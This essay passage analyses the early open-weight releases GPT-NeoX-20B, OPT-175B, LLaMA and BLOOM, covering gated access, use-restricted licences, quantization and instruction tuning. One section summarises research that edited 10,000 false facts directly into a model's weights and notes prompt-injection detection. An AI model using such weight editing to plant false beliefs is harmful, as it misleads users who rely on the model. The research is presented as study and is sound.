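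Black and colleagues designed much of GPT-NeoX-20B to be good at programming, but they published the weights without measuring that ability because they found the existing tests too difficult and costly to run. They also found that scores depend heavily on the marking method. On a widely used multiple-choice test, they could compare the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A to D or to the full text of the answers. Switching to the full text raised scores by about as much as increasing a model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

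EleutherAI was probably right that GPT-NeoX-20B was not catastrophically dangerous. The best evidence is that all language models at the time were weak. For example, they scored low on biology questions. The use of GPT-3 without disaster is weaker evidence.

### Research that used the weights

The expected benefits of releasing the model were easier to verify than its expected safety. Black and colleagues could already list seven papers that earlier public models had made possible, including studies of how much models memorise of their training text, and GPT-NeoX-20B soon made more papers possible.

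Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changed facts directly in the weights, without ordinary fine-tuning. They first identified the layers that a model uses to recall facts. They then treated the weights *W* in each of these layers as a kind of lookup table, which turns a key *k* (a subject, such as Michael Jordan) into a value *m* (a property, such as the sport he plays). To insert new facts, they calculated the weights that make the total error

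Σ‖*Wk* − *m*‖²

as small as possible over the old facts and the new ones together, so that the new facts disturb the old ones as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues used this method to insert 10,000 false statements into GPT-NeoX-20B. Afterwards the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 97.2% of cases, up from 16.8%, and in 82.2% when they rephrased the question. The edits also did some damage to related facts they had meant to leave alone. The model favored the correct answer on 70.8% of questions about these facts, down from 81.6%. The method requires access to a model's weights. It could correct a model's errors with little computation, but Meng and colleagues warned that a malicious person could use it to insert false information.

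In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) studied how a model's prediction of the next word develops from layer to layer. GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 layers, and people normally see only the final prediction. For each layer, the researchers trained a small converter that turns the layer's numbers into a provisional prediction. This method gave more accurate predictions across the layers of GPT-NeoX-20B and a related family of models than an earlier method, which had been unreliable on several models, including BLOOM. The researchers could also use the pattern of provisional predictions to detect prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in the text given to a model), often with near-perfect accuracy.

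Some questions could be studied only because EleutherAI had published the training data, the Pile, as well as the weights. For example, other researchers found that GPT-J did better on arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared more often in the Pile, which suggests that it was partly recalling answers. EleutherAI also offered to share copies of GPT-NeoX-20B saved at intervals during training, so that people could study how the model learned, but around the end of 2022 it reported that it had received no serious requests.

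Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, later argued before a US Senate forum that private models are no safer and that their dangers are "just hidden". In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she also described academics who helped Google build a tool on top of Minerva, its private mathematics model, and lost access when the project ended.

### The objection that releases speed up AI

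Another possible harm, besides misuse, was speed. Some people concerned about AI safety feared that open models would hasten the arrival of dangerous systems by helping everyone do research. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated that only about one AI paper in 100 was about safety. By that estimate, if a model helps all researchers equally, most of the help goes to other work.

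An EleutherAI member replied that its models were so far behind the leading ones that they contributed very little to more capable AI, whereas safety research might need large language models to produce anything useful for future systems. The response was that GPT-NeoX-20B did help safety research, but that it was still unclear how far developers should open up models for that purpose, since "a non-aligned researcher", one not working on safety, could benefit too.

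STaR's later history makes EleutherAI's reply less convincing. *STaR* appeared in March 2022, and *RL-STaR* (2024) lists at least seven methods that extend it, several of them for mathematics. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), a person with knowledge of OpenAI's project said it had similarities to STaR. This does not prove that OpenAI borrowed the idea, and one of STaR's lead authors also worked at Google, which had large models of its own. But it shows how a leading laboratory could benefit from the release of a model much weaker than its own. Outsiders use the weak model to develop a method and publish it, and the laboratory then applies the method to a strong model, which withdrawing the weights afterwards would not undo.

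By EleutherAI's count, five public language models were larger than GPT-NeoX-20B by December 2022, and the biggest matched GPT-3. The group decided that researchers no longer depended on it for access to large models, and turned to studying them. It became a non-profit institute in 2023. EleutherAI now also develops safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning of open-weight models, and in 2025 it tested whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data would help.

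## Meta's OPT-175B

Meta released its OPT models on 3 May 2022, three months after EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B. OPT stands for Open Pre-trained Transformers. Transformers are the kind of neural network used in almost all large language models. Meta trained nine OPT models on the same text, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

Anyone could immediately download the seven models with up to 30 billion parameters. Meta had added the 66-billion-parameter model by 23 May, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022). People who wanted OPT-175B itself had to apply. All the models had the same licence, which allowed only non-commercial use. EleutherAI's licence, by contrast, had permitted commercial use, as would BLOOM's in July.

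Meta also published its training code and a logbook in which staff had recorded the training daily. Zhang and colleagues report that over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Sometimes the model's errors suddenly began to grow, so staff resumed from an earlier saved copy with smaller adjustments to the weights. Such details, which developers usually leave out of their papers, are useful mainly to organisations rich enough to train their own large models. Meta restricted access to the weights but not to the logbook, though it could not recall either after release.

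### Who got the weights

Meta offered OPT-175B to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. It gave priority to applicants who linked to their earlier publications, wrote from a university or industry laboratory email address, and described their planned research in detail. Staff checked this information by hand.

By 26 July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access, and Meta AI had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. That is roughly one approval for every seven requests, but this ratio only approximates the acceptance rate, because several people at one university may have applied separately and Meta was still working through the requests. Applicants planned to work on protein design, translation of languages with little written material, moderation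 of online platforms and a study of bias in survey interviews, among other projects.

These criteria select people with a reputation to lose, which probably deters careless or malicious use. They also favour established researchers. The hobbyists who founded EleutherAI would have ranked low on all but the last.

The gate was weaker as a way of keeping the weights contained. Meta had to rely on the security and honesty of every recipient, and a single leak would have been enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 668 had a 0.1% chance of letting the weights out, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be

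1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁸ ≈ 0.49.

A recipient could also let others use the model without sharing the file. In 2022 the academic team behind Alpa, a program for running large models on many GPUs, put OPT-175B on a public website where anyone could generate text with it for free, without going through Meta's screening.

### Meta's reasons

Meta AI argued that researchers without direct access could not properly study why large language models produce biased or toxic text, or design ways to detect and prevent it, which left that work to the few organisations that could afford such a model. Zhang and colleagues added that the whole research community should define terms such as risk, harm and bias, and could do so only if it had models to study. A shared model would also let researchers reproduce one another's results, which is difficult with an API because the company may change the model behind it.

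Meta's other reason was the environmental impact of training. Zhang and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B had emitted the equivalent of 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with published estimates of 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for DeepMind's Gopher. Each laboratory that trained its own model of this size in order to study it would add to the emissions.

The 75 tons cover only the final training, and Meta estimated that preliminary experiments, smaller models and idle time would roughly double the figure. Developers also calculate emissions in different ways. More importantly, a release reduces emissions only if it stops somebody from training another model. Most of the 668 approved entities could never have afforded to train one. BigScience could, but it had begun training BLOOM in March, before OPT-175B came out, and continued afterward. The emissions argument is a reason to share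 weights with other large laboratories, and it applies equally to gated and open releases.

### What Meta's own tests found

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B mainly with GPT-3, which they had set out to replicate. Across 14 standard language tests, OPT-175B's average score was close to GPT-3's when the prompt contained no worked examples and somewhat lower when the prompt included them.

To measure toxicity, Meta's researchers used 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection. They generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening, and used software to estimate how likely each continuation was to be toxic. OPT-175B had a higher toxicity rate than either PaLM or Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API. With all three models, more toxic openings led to more toxic continuations.

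Other tests gave a more mixed picture.

| Test | Meaning of a higher score | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising racist or sexist statements, no examples in the prompt | Better recognition | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| The same, with several examples and a yes-or-no answer | Better recognition | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| CrowS-Pairs: preferring a stereotyped sentence to its opposite | More stereotyped | 67.2 | 69.5 |
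| StereoSet: preferring a stereotyped sentence or continuation | More stereotyped | 60.8 | 59.9 |

OPT-175B was better than Davinci at recognising hate speech but also more likely to generate toxic text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that both results came from the large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion in the training data. They also thought that OpenAI might have added safety controls to Davinci since the original GPT-3. If so, those controls account for part of the difference.

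In a test of conversation, OPT-175B did worse on unsafe topics than BlenderBot 1, a much smaller chatbot that Meta had fine-tuned on selected dialogues. OPT-175B scored 0.567 for unsafe responses, against BlenderBot's 0.250. The result suggested that similar fine-tuning could partly fix the problem, and Zhang and colleagues recommended it to anyone building a chatbot from OPT-175B.

Meta's researchers reported that OPT-175B often produced toxic or stereotyped text even from fairly innocuous prompts, and that adversarial prompts, written to provoke such text, were "trivial to find". They did not apply any mitigations because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. They considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

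### Whether the findings justified the gate

These findings are a good reason to let researchers study the model. Studying the causes of toxic output, or comparing ways to reduce it, requires a model its developer has not already adjusted. Meta's licence also fit its judgement that the model was not ready for commercial use. A company that put OPT-175B into a product would have exposed ordinary users to its flaws, and most companies can be expected to obey a licence.

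They are a weaker reason to withhold the model from everyone. Toxic text does harm, but Meta had measured that harm before release, and earlier models could already produce such text. The irreversibility argument depends on harms that nobody has found yet. Meta tested OPT-175B only through prompts, which revealed little about those harms because anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model.

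Restricting access to OPT-175B is harder to justify from the toxicity results. Meta had trained OPT-66B on the same text, with no more mitigation, and let anyone download it, so someone who wanted to produce racist abuse in bulk had little need for the larger model. For this kind of misuse, *r* in the earlier calculation, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, was probably high.

A better defence is that the largest model was the most likely to have unknown abilities. Experiments that Kojima and colleagues published the same month support this, since step-by-step prompting helped models of GPT-3's size and did almost nothing for small ones. But Zhang and colleagues, arguing that researchers needed a range of models, cited evidence that abilities may change suddenly at sizes well below 175 billion parameters. That evidence casts doubt on drawing the line between 66 billion and 175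 billion. Their bias and toxicity results offer no reason to draw it there, because they cover only the largest model.

Meta described the restriction on access to OPT-175B as temporary. It wanted to expand access methodically and learn from researchers before it considered allowing uses beyond research. Such a delay is sensible if people learn something from it. But the 66-billion-parameter model had already been released and could not be recalled, so what researchers learned could affect only the decision about OPT-175B.

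### Instruction tuning

Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B handled direct instructions and questions badly, though this soon changed. Instead of carrying out an instruction, the model tended to write a dialogue that began with it. They suggested that the model might improve with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions, together with good responses. OpenAI had recently done something similar with GPT-3.

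In December 2022 Iyer, Lin and colleagues at Meta published *OPT-IML*, for which they fine-tuned the OPT models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters on about 2,000 language tasks from eight existing collections. The fine-tuning used less than 1% as much text as the original training. When prompts contained no worked examples, average accuracy on the standard tests from the first OPT paper rose by about six or seven percentage points at both sizes. The gains were uneven, with none on several tests of common sense.

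The change was larger on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including medicine, law and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists 26.1% for the original 30-billion-parameter model and 43.2% for the instruction-tuned one. Anyone running this test in May 2022 would have concluded that the model could hardly do better than chance.

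Part of the increase probably comes from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, since a model may have learned a fact in training and still choose the wrong letter. The distinction matters little to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a user of the tuned model gets the correct answer more often either way and can ask for it in plain language.

Meta did this work itself, and its staff had named the method in advance, so the direction of the change was expected. Its size was hard to predict without running the experiment. The gate would not have stopped outsiders from doing the same, at least with the 30-billion-parameter model, because they already had the weights and the task collections were public.

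The improved model did not replace the original ones. The 66-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had released without mitigations was still available on Hugging Face in August 2026 and had been downloaded 3,829 times in the previous month.

### Falling hardware costs

Meta's code required 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs to run OPT-175B, so most individuals could not run the model even if they could get the weights. Over the next ten months, researchers, some of them at Meta, removed most of this hardware requirement.

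They did so partly by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Simple rounding works on small models but can badly damage large ones. In *LLM.int8()* (August 2022), Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues traced the problem to a few unusually large values that arise while a large model runs. They handled the calculations involving those values at 16 bits and the rest, more than 99.9% of the total, at 8 bits. This halved the memory needed with no measurable loss of accuracy.

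Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) went further in *GPTQ*, published in October. Their program rounds a layer's weights in sequence and, after each step, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It compressed OPT-175B to three bits per weight in about four hours on one GPU. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 8.34 to 8.68 on a set of Wikipedia articles, whereas simple rounding to three bits raised it above 7,000.

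Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used an even smaller GPU. Their system, *FlexGen*, combines compression with offloading, which fetches weights from ordinary memory or disk as needed. These transfers are slow, so the program processes many texts at once and uses each transfer for all of them.

| Date | Method | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | GPUs needed for OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
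| May 2022 | Meta's code | 16 | 350 GB | 16 V100s |
| August 2022 | LLM.int8() | 8 | 175 GB | 8 home graphics cards with 24 GB each |
| October 2022 | GPTQ | 3 | About 66 GB | 1 with 80 GB |
| March 2023 | FlexGen | 4 | About 88 GB | 1 with 16 GB, plus a large main memory and disk |

FlexGen produced about one token per second in total while working on 144 texts at once. Each text therefore grew by one token every two and a half minutes or so, which is too slow for conversation. But at that rate the program would finish 144 texts of 100 tokens each in about four hours, which is fast enough for bulk work such as producing spam or fake reviews.

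OpenAI's point in 2020, that few organisations could have run GPT-3 anyway, held only for the hardware and software of the time. If a developer counts on the cost of running a model to limit misuse, other people can lower that cost after release, and the developer cannot raise it again. The cost also excludes poorly funded researchers, the people Meta most wanted to help, and they gained when it fell. Outside researchers helped to lower it, and they could test their methods at full scale because Meta had shared the weights.

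### The LLaMA leak

In November 2022 Meta published the weights of Galactica, a model for scientific text, and closed the public demonstration within days. Its next major language models, called LLaMA, had access restrictions similar to those of OPT-175B. Meta announced the four models, of 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered them to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights by BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another.

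Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA had lasted a week before the weights leaked. By then, OPT-175B had been under similar restrictions for ten months without a leak that attracted comparable attention. Luck may explain some of the difference, but LLaMA was also far more attractive. Touvron and colleagues reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. At 16 bits per weight, it took up 26 GB, compared with 350 GB for OPT-175B, and at four bits it would fit on an ordinary laptop. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook.

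Gated access is therefore likely to fail soonest for the models that the most people want and can run, and developers have the most reason to worry about unrestricted access to those same models. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies of LLaMA, but people kept sharing the files. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter that the company should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given how few protections it had put in place.

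The leak did not defeat the purpose of sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, who still received the models, but Meta could no longer choose who else used them. When Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, it allowed most commercial uses and no longer tried to restrict the weights to researchers.

### Meta's position in late 2026

Meta became the best-known American advocate of open models. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also said that year that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to release (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

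Meta then released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, as a closed model in April 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company planned to open versions of its new models later, after checking that they did not add new levels of safety risk, and that it wanted to keep some parts proprietary. Meta thus had both commercial and safety reasons to keep the model closed, and it is difficult to tell from outside how much each contributed.

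The company began releasing large models again that summer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for consumer hardware, published in August under Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that EleutherAI had used. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same month, Zuckerberg called the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Meta had released OPT-175B in 2022 because it wanted more researchers to examine an immature technology, but by 2026 it wanted everyone to have a powerful one.

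In his essay, Zuckerberg committed Meta to releasing some of its models, but not necessarily all of them (Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, its strongest model at the time, in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

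On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, a sparse model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Anyone can download it, and many developers can use it commercially for free. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Mac Studio desktop computers can hold the whole model. It has more than four times as many parameters as OPT-175B, which needed 16 data-centre GPUs.

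Meta now tests for much more than it did in 2022. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Staff usually measure a model's dangerous abilities before they add safeguards, and they try to elicit the most it can do with the tools available in the planned form of release. The OPT tests did not account for elicitation in this way, although for an open model the relevant tools include ones that nobody has built yet. Meta also commits to updating its risk report if it opens a previously closed model, because users can then do more with it.

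Muse Spark Open also received extra safety training because its weights would be public, and Meta reports strong safeguards in every category of risk it measured. In the same announcement, Meta invites users to fine-tune the model, which can remove such safeguards. Meta judged that the model met its thresholds for release and published detailed results in a model card. It promised the full evaluation report "soon", but people would already have downloaded the weights by the time the report came out.

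## BigScience's BLOOM

Two months after Meta offered OPT-175B to approved researchers, BigScience let anyone download BLOOM, a model of almost the same size. BLOOM's licence allowed commercial use but listed 13 things users must not do with it.

The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company behind the model-hosting site, and the two French public bodies that had built and ran the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), they were discussing what AI researchers could do with the machine's roughly 2,700 GPUs, and soon settled on training a language model with about 100 billion parameters. One of the bodies, GENCI, granted the computing time. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed directly. They included linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists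 as well as computer scientists, and worked in 30 groups. The final training used about a seventh of Jean Zay's GPUs.

### Reasons for release

BigScience wanted a large model that companies did not control. Akiki and colleagues complained that companies trained most such models privately, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models were most likely to harm. According to *BLOOM*, EleutherAI had been the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience began. BigScience was only partly independent of companies, since Hugging Face helped pay for the project, supplied many of its leading members, and had a commercial interest in people sharing models. But the French government also funded the project, and publishing the model gave the public access to work it had helped pay for.

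Another aim was to serve people who do not use English. BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and let any group of three or more fluent participants add another if they agreed to choose sources and guide the processing. The resulting training collection held 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and about 30% of it was English. Coverage was very uneven. The Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, totaled about 0.4 gigabytes, and Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, had 170 kilobytes, less text than a short novel.

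BigScience also documented where its data came from and asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use it. It published 223 of the collection's 498 parts and withheld the others because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the owners. Researchers who needed the withheld data could apply for access, while the model's weights were available without an application.

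Restricting access as Meta did would have conflicted with the project's aims. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Social Context of LLMs* that they wanted language communities to be able to examine the model regardless of location or affiliation. Meta had favoured applicants with previous publications and institutional email addresses, which many speakers of the smaller languages would have lacked.

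### How BigScience chose its terms

BigScience first considered a non-commercial licence like Meta's. Jernite and colleagues explain that participants found "commercial" hard to define and often less relevant to the risk of harm than other aspects of how a model is used. A hospital that lets a language model advise patients for free may do more damage than a company that sells a tool for summarising reports.

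BigScience used an existing idea, the Responsible AI License (RAIL), which restricts particular uses. It drew the restrictions from the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act.

BigScience dated the licence 19 May 2022, when BLOOM was still in training, and released the model in July. The participants therefore wrote the list of forbidden uses before they could test the finished model. Jernite and colleagues acknowledged that their tests could reveal severe bias but not show that a bias was absent. They added that earlier methods were of limited help because most were designed for English.

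### What the licence contains

The licence lets anyone, anywhere in the world, copy, modify, publish and sell BLOOM without paying a fee. The copyright permission is perpetual and "irrevocable", provided the user keeps to the terms. BigScience therefore gave up the legal as well as the technical power to recall the model from users who complied.

An attachment then lists the forbidden uses. Some involve an intention to harm, while others are ordinary tasks for which BigScience thought the model unsuitable. Users may not use BLOOM:

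- to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- to defame, disparage or harass people, or to impersonate them
- to publish text without stating clearly that a machine generated it
- to give medical advice or interpret medical results
- to make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights
- to generate information for use in law enforcement, the courts, or immigration and asylum cases
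- in any way that breaks an applicable law.

The licence also requires people who share BLOOM, or offer it as an online service, to include the restrictions as an enforceable part of their own agreement with users and to give recipients a copy of the licence. They can otherwise choose their own terms and charge money. The same requirements apply to "derivatives", which include fine-tuned versions of BLOOM and other models trained on its output to behave similarly.

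The licence has one provision that resembles a recall. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, and users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But a downloaded weights file has no connection to BigScience, so BigScience could not restrict or update it remotely. If BigScience had found a dangerous ability, it could have published a corrected version and reminded users of their duty to adopt it. A careful company would probably have complied, but anyone who wanted the dangerous ability would have kept the old file.

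In August 2022 the licence's creators published a version that developers could apply to any model, and Stability AI adapted the BLOOM licence for Stable Diffusion. The creators used the name OpenRAIL for licences that restrict uses but allow free copying and redistribution. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a licence that restricts certain uses and requires people to pass the restrictions on. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.

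### Restricting uses instead of access

A use-restricted licence is a partial answer to the irreversibility argument. If the threat of a lawsuit deters people from misusing the model, the expected harm of a release falls even though the developer cannot undo it.

In the calculation in the section on irreversibility, waiting was better than publishing at once under the first set of invented values. A licence would have to prevent about 55% of the harm to make the two options equally good.

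How much misuse a licence prevents depends on who would misuse the model. Companies can be identified and have money to lose, and their lawyers read licences. The Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom, for example, wrote an internal guide to BLOOM's terms, the *BigScience RAIL Guide*. It tells staff that a model they fine-tune from BLOOM must carry the same restrictions, and it refers a proposed tool for screening job applicants to the company's open-source office for review, even though a person would make the final decision. This is good evidence that the licence can influence an identifiable firm, but an anonymous person who runs BLOOM on a rented computer to harass someone has much less to fear from it.

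The list also reflects what its writers foresaw in May 2022. It does not mention weapons or malicious software, even though BLOOM was trained on 13 programming languages. The ban on illegal uses covers some of these gaps and extends to anything legislators later outlaw, but the law already forbids those uses, so the licence adds only a private claim. The licence permits unforeseen uses that are harmful but legal unless another item happens to cover them, and no clause lets BigScience lengthen the list for copies that people already have. Later licences did add restrictions, and by 2025 a clause against creating malware was among the most popular in an online tool for writing RAIL licences.

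Some restrictions were also too broad. *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, posted by yjernite on Hugging Face, invited comments, and the researcher murawaki objected to the rule about labelling machine-written text. Murawaki works on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which may one day help people evade censorship, and a label would defeat that purpose. The licence's creators suggested that people in this position ask the developer for an exemption, but this is practical only while a developer is available to grant one.

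### Who could enforce it

BLOOM's licence names the "participants of BigScience" as the licensor. In June 2022, before the model was released, Jernite and colleagues described the collaboration as winding down. A temporary group of volunteers and researchers is poorly placed to look for misuse or pay for lawsuits.

In January 2023, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examined the general version of the licence in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. He pointed out that people who share a model must make the restrictions enforceable but have no clear duty to enforce them. He also thought it unclear who else could enforce them. If someone used a company's improved version of a BigScience model to harass a stranger online, Mitchell could not tell from the text whether the victim could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. He thought a stronger licence could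 have required companies to act and given victims a clear right to sue.

The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* says the license's creators deliberately left enforcement to each developer. They thought the restrictions would deter people even if nobody was actively enforcing them, because someone always could, but conceded that for some misuses "the mere presence of the restrictions" might not be enough.

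Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, one of the creators, later defended RAILs more fully in *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023). He compared them with established software licences such as the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their changes. Most developers respect the GPL as a norm of their community, however well they know its legal details, and he hoped that AI developers would come to treat use restrictions in the same way. Everyone who passes a model on must include the restrictions, so many people can enforce them. He considered this better than an ordinary open-source licence, which gives the developer no control over use.

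The comparison with the GPL is only partly convincing. A company that breaks the GPL usually does so in a product that others can buy and inspect. A person who breaks BLOOM's licence may leave behind only some text, with nothing to show which model generated it. Supporters of RAILs have acknowledged the problem. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues wrote in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking", because existing software can detect whether a project uses a model but not what people do with it.

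*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, an early paper on such licences published in 2020, stated that "Licenses are only useful if they are enforced" and observed that ending a customer's access to an API is simpler than going to court. A developer that has released its weights can enforce the licence only in court, which is slower and more expensive.

### Legal doubts

The licence may also lack a firm legal basis. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise be infringement. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright law probably doesn't protect weights, because they can be seen as purely functional, like a procedure. If so, people don't need BigScience's permission to copy BLOOM, and breaking the licence's conditions doesn't infringe any right.

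BigScience could still argue that users had agreed to a contract. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so someone who gets the file from a friend without accepting any terms may not be bound. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves unprotected.

By December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. They mention that San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open image models, but that case relied on California's business law rather than a licence. They think legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because private restrictions can discourage honest research and limit competition.

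McDuff and colleagues reported in May 2025 that no court had tested use restrictions of this kind. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of anyone enforcing BLOOM's licence. This could mean that the licence deterred misuse or that misuse went undetected, and no one can tell which without some way of observing what users do.

### Do people pass the restrictions on?

Compliance with the duty to pass restrictions on is easier to check. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a project used a model with a RAIL or similar AI licence, the project's own licence was of that kind in only 0.4% of cases. In more than 109,000 cases, the project had a permissive licence with no such restrictions.

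The 0.4% figure probably makes compliance look worse than it is. Many of these projects contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where users can find the original licence. A programmer who gives away the code but not the weights may not have triggered the duty. Under an older set of compatibility rules, which ignores the special terms of AI licences, only 3.2% of the links between models and projects were conflicts, compared with 35.5% under the rules that Jewitt and colleagues wrote. Still, someone who reads only the project's licence would not learn about BLOOM's restrictions, so those restrictions can hardly become the shared norm that Muñoz Ferrandis hoped for. A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), advises owners who need compliance to add contracts or gated access, which would mean giving up the unrestricted download that BigScience wanted.

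### The objection from open-source developers

Open-source developers object to the restrictions even if they work. In their tradition, people should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute modified versions. A ban on medical or legal uses contradicts the first of these freedoms. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, began work on a definition for AI partly in response to RAILs, and that definition does not allow such restrictions.

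Use restrictions also cause practical problems. The GPL forbids adding restrictions, so developers cannot combine GPL code with code under a use-restricted licence. Companies must also have lawyers check each new set of forbidden uses. McDuff and colleagues found that, of the models with a stated licence on Hugging Face in 2025, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. Some developers have dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek applied them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

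### BLOOMZ

In November 2022, four months after BLOOM's release, BigScience members showed that further training could greatly improve the model. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) used instruction tuning, as Meta did with OPT a month later, and called the improved model BLOOMZ. Niklas Muennighoff, who wrote most of the paper, assembled the training examples from 83 existing datasets in the same 46 languages as BLOOM's original data. The instructions were in English even when the material was in another language. The largest model trained on 2.09 billion tokens of these examples, about 0.6% as much text as BLOOM's original training used.

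The researchers kept three kinds of task out of the new training and used them as tests. In one, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The original BLOOM scored close to chance on average when the prompt contained no worked examples. The table gives BLOOMZ's percentage of correct answers, first in languages that BigScience had included in the training data and then in others, such as Japanese and Russian.

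| Test | Chance | BLOOMZ, included languages | BLOOMZ, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 33.3 | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| XCOPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 50 | 72.5 | 54.3 |
| XStoryCloze: choose the right ending for a story | 50 | 81.7 | 61.6 |
| XWinograd: work out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 60.1 | 56.0 |

Training on English tasks alone raised BLOOM's sentence-completion scores in several languages by more than 50%. The results in the other languages surprised the researchers, who searched BLOOM's original training data for an explanation and found that it accidentally included small amounts of these languages. Thai made up about 0.006% of a sample, which suggests that BLOOM was trained on about 20 million tokens of it. The gains in these languages were modest except on XNLI and XStoryCloze.

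BLOOMZ is a clear but mild example of post-release discovery. BigScience had already used the method on a smaller model in 2021, so it could expect an improvement, though not its size or its spread to other languages. Part of the change probably came from eliciting abilities that BLOOM already had, because the researchers had tested BLOOM without adjusting the prompts to suit it. Some abilities also got worse. BLOOM solved 15.5% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt and BLOOMZ solved 12.1%, apparently because the new training favored short answers.

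BigScience released BLOOMZ under BLOOM's licence, which required derived models to keep its restrictions. But Sutawika and colleagues also gave the same training to mT5, a family of multilingual models that Google had already made public, to produce mT0. With 13 billion parameters, mT0 did better than BLOOMZ on the held-out tasks, and its Apache 2.0 licence forbade no uses. Someone who wanted these abilities for a purpose that BigScience had banned could use mT0 instead, which was also far cheaper to run.

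### Whether anyone found a harmful ability

There is no well-documented case of anyone finding a dangerous ability in BLOOM after its release. BigScience had expected the model's known faults, such as biased text.

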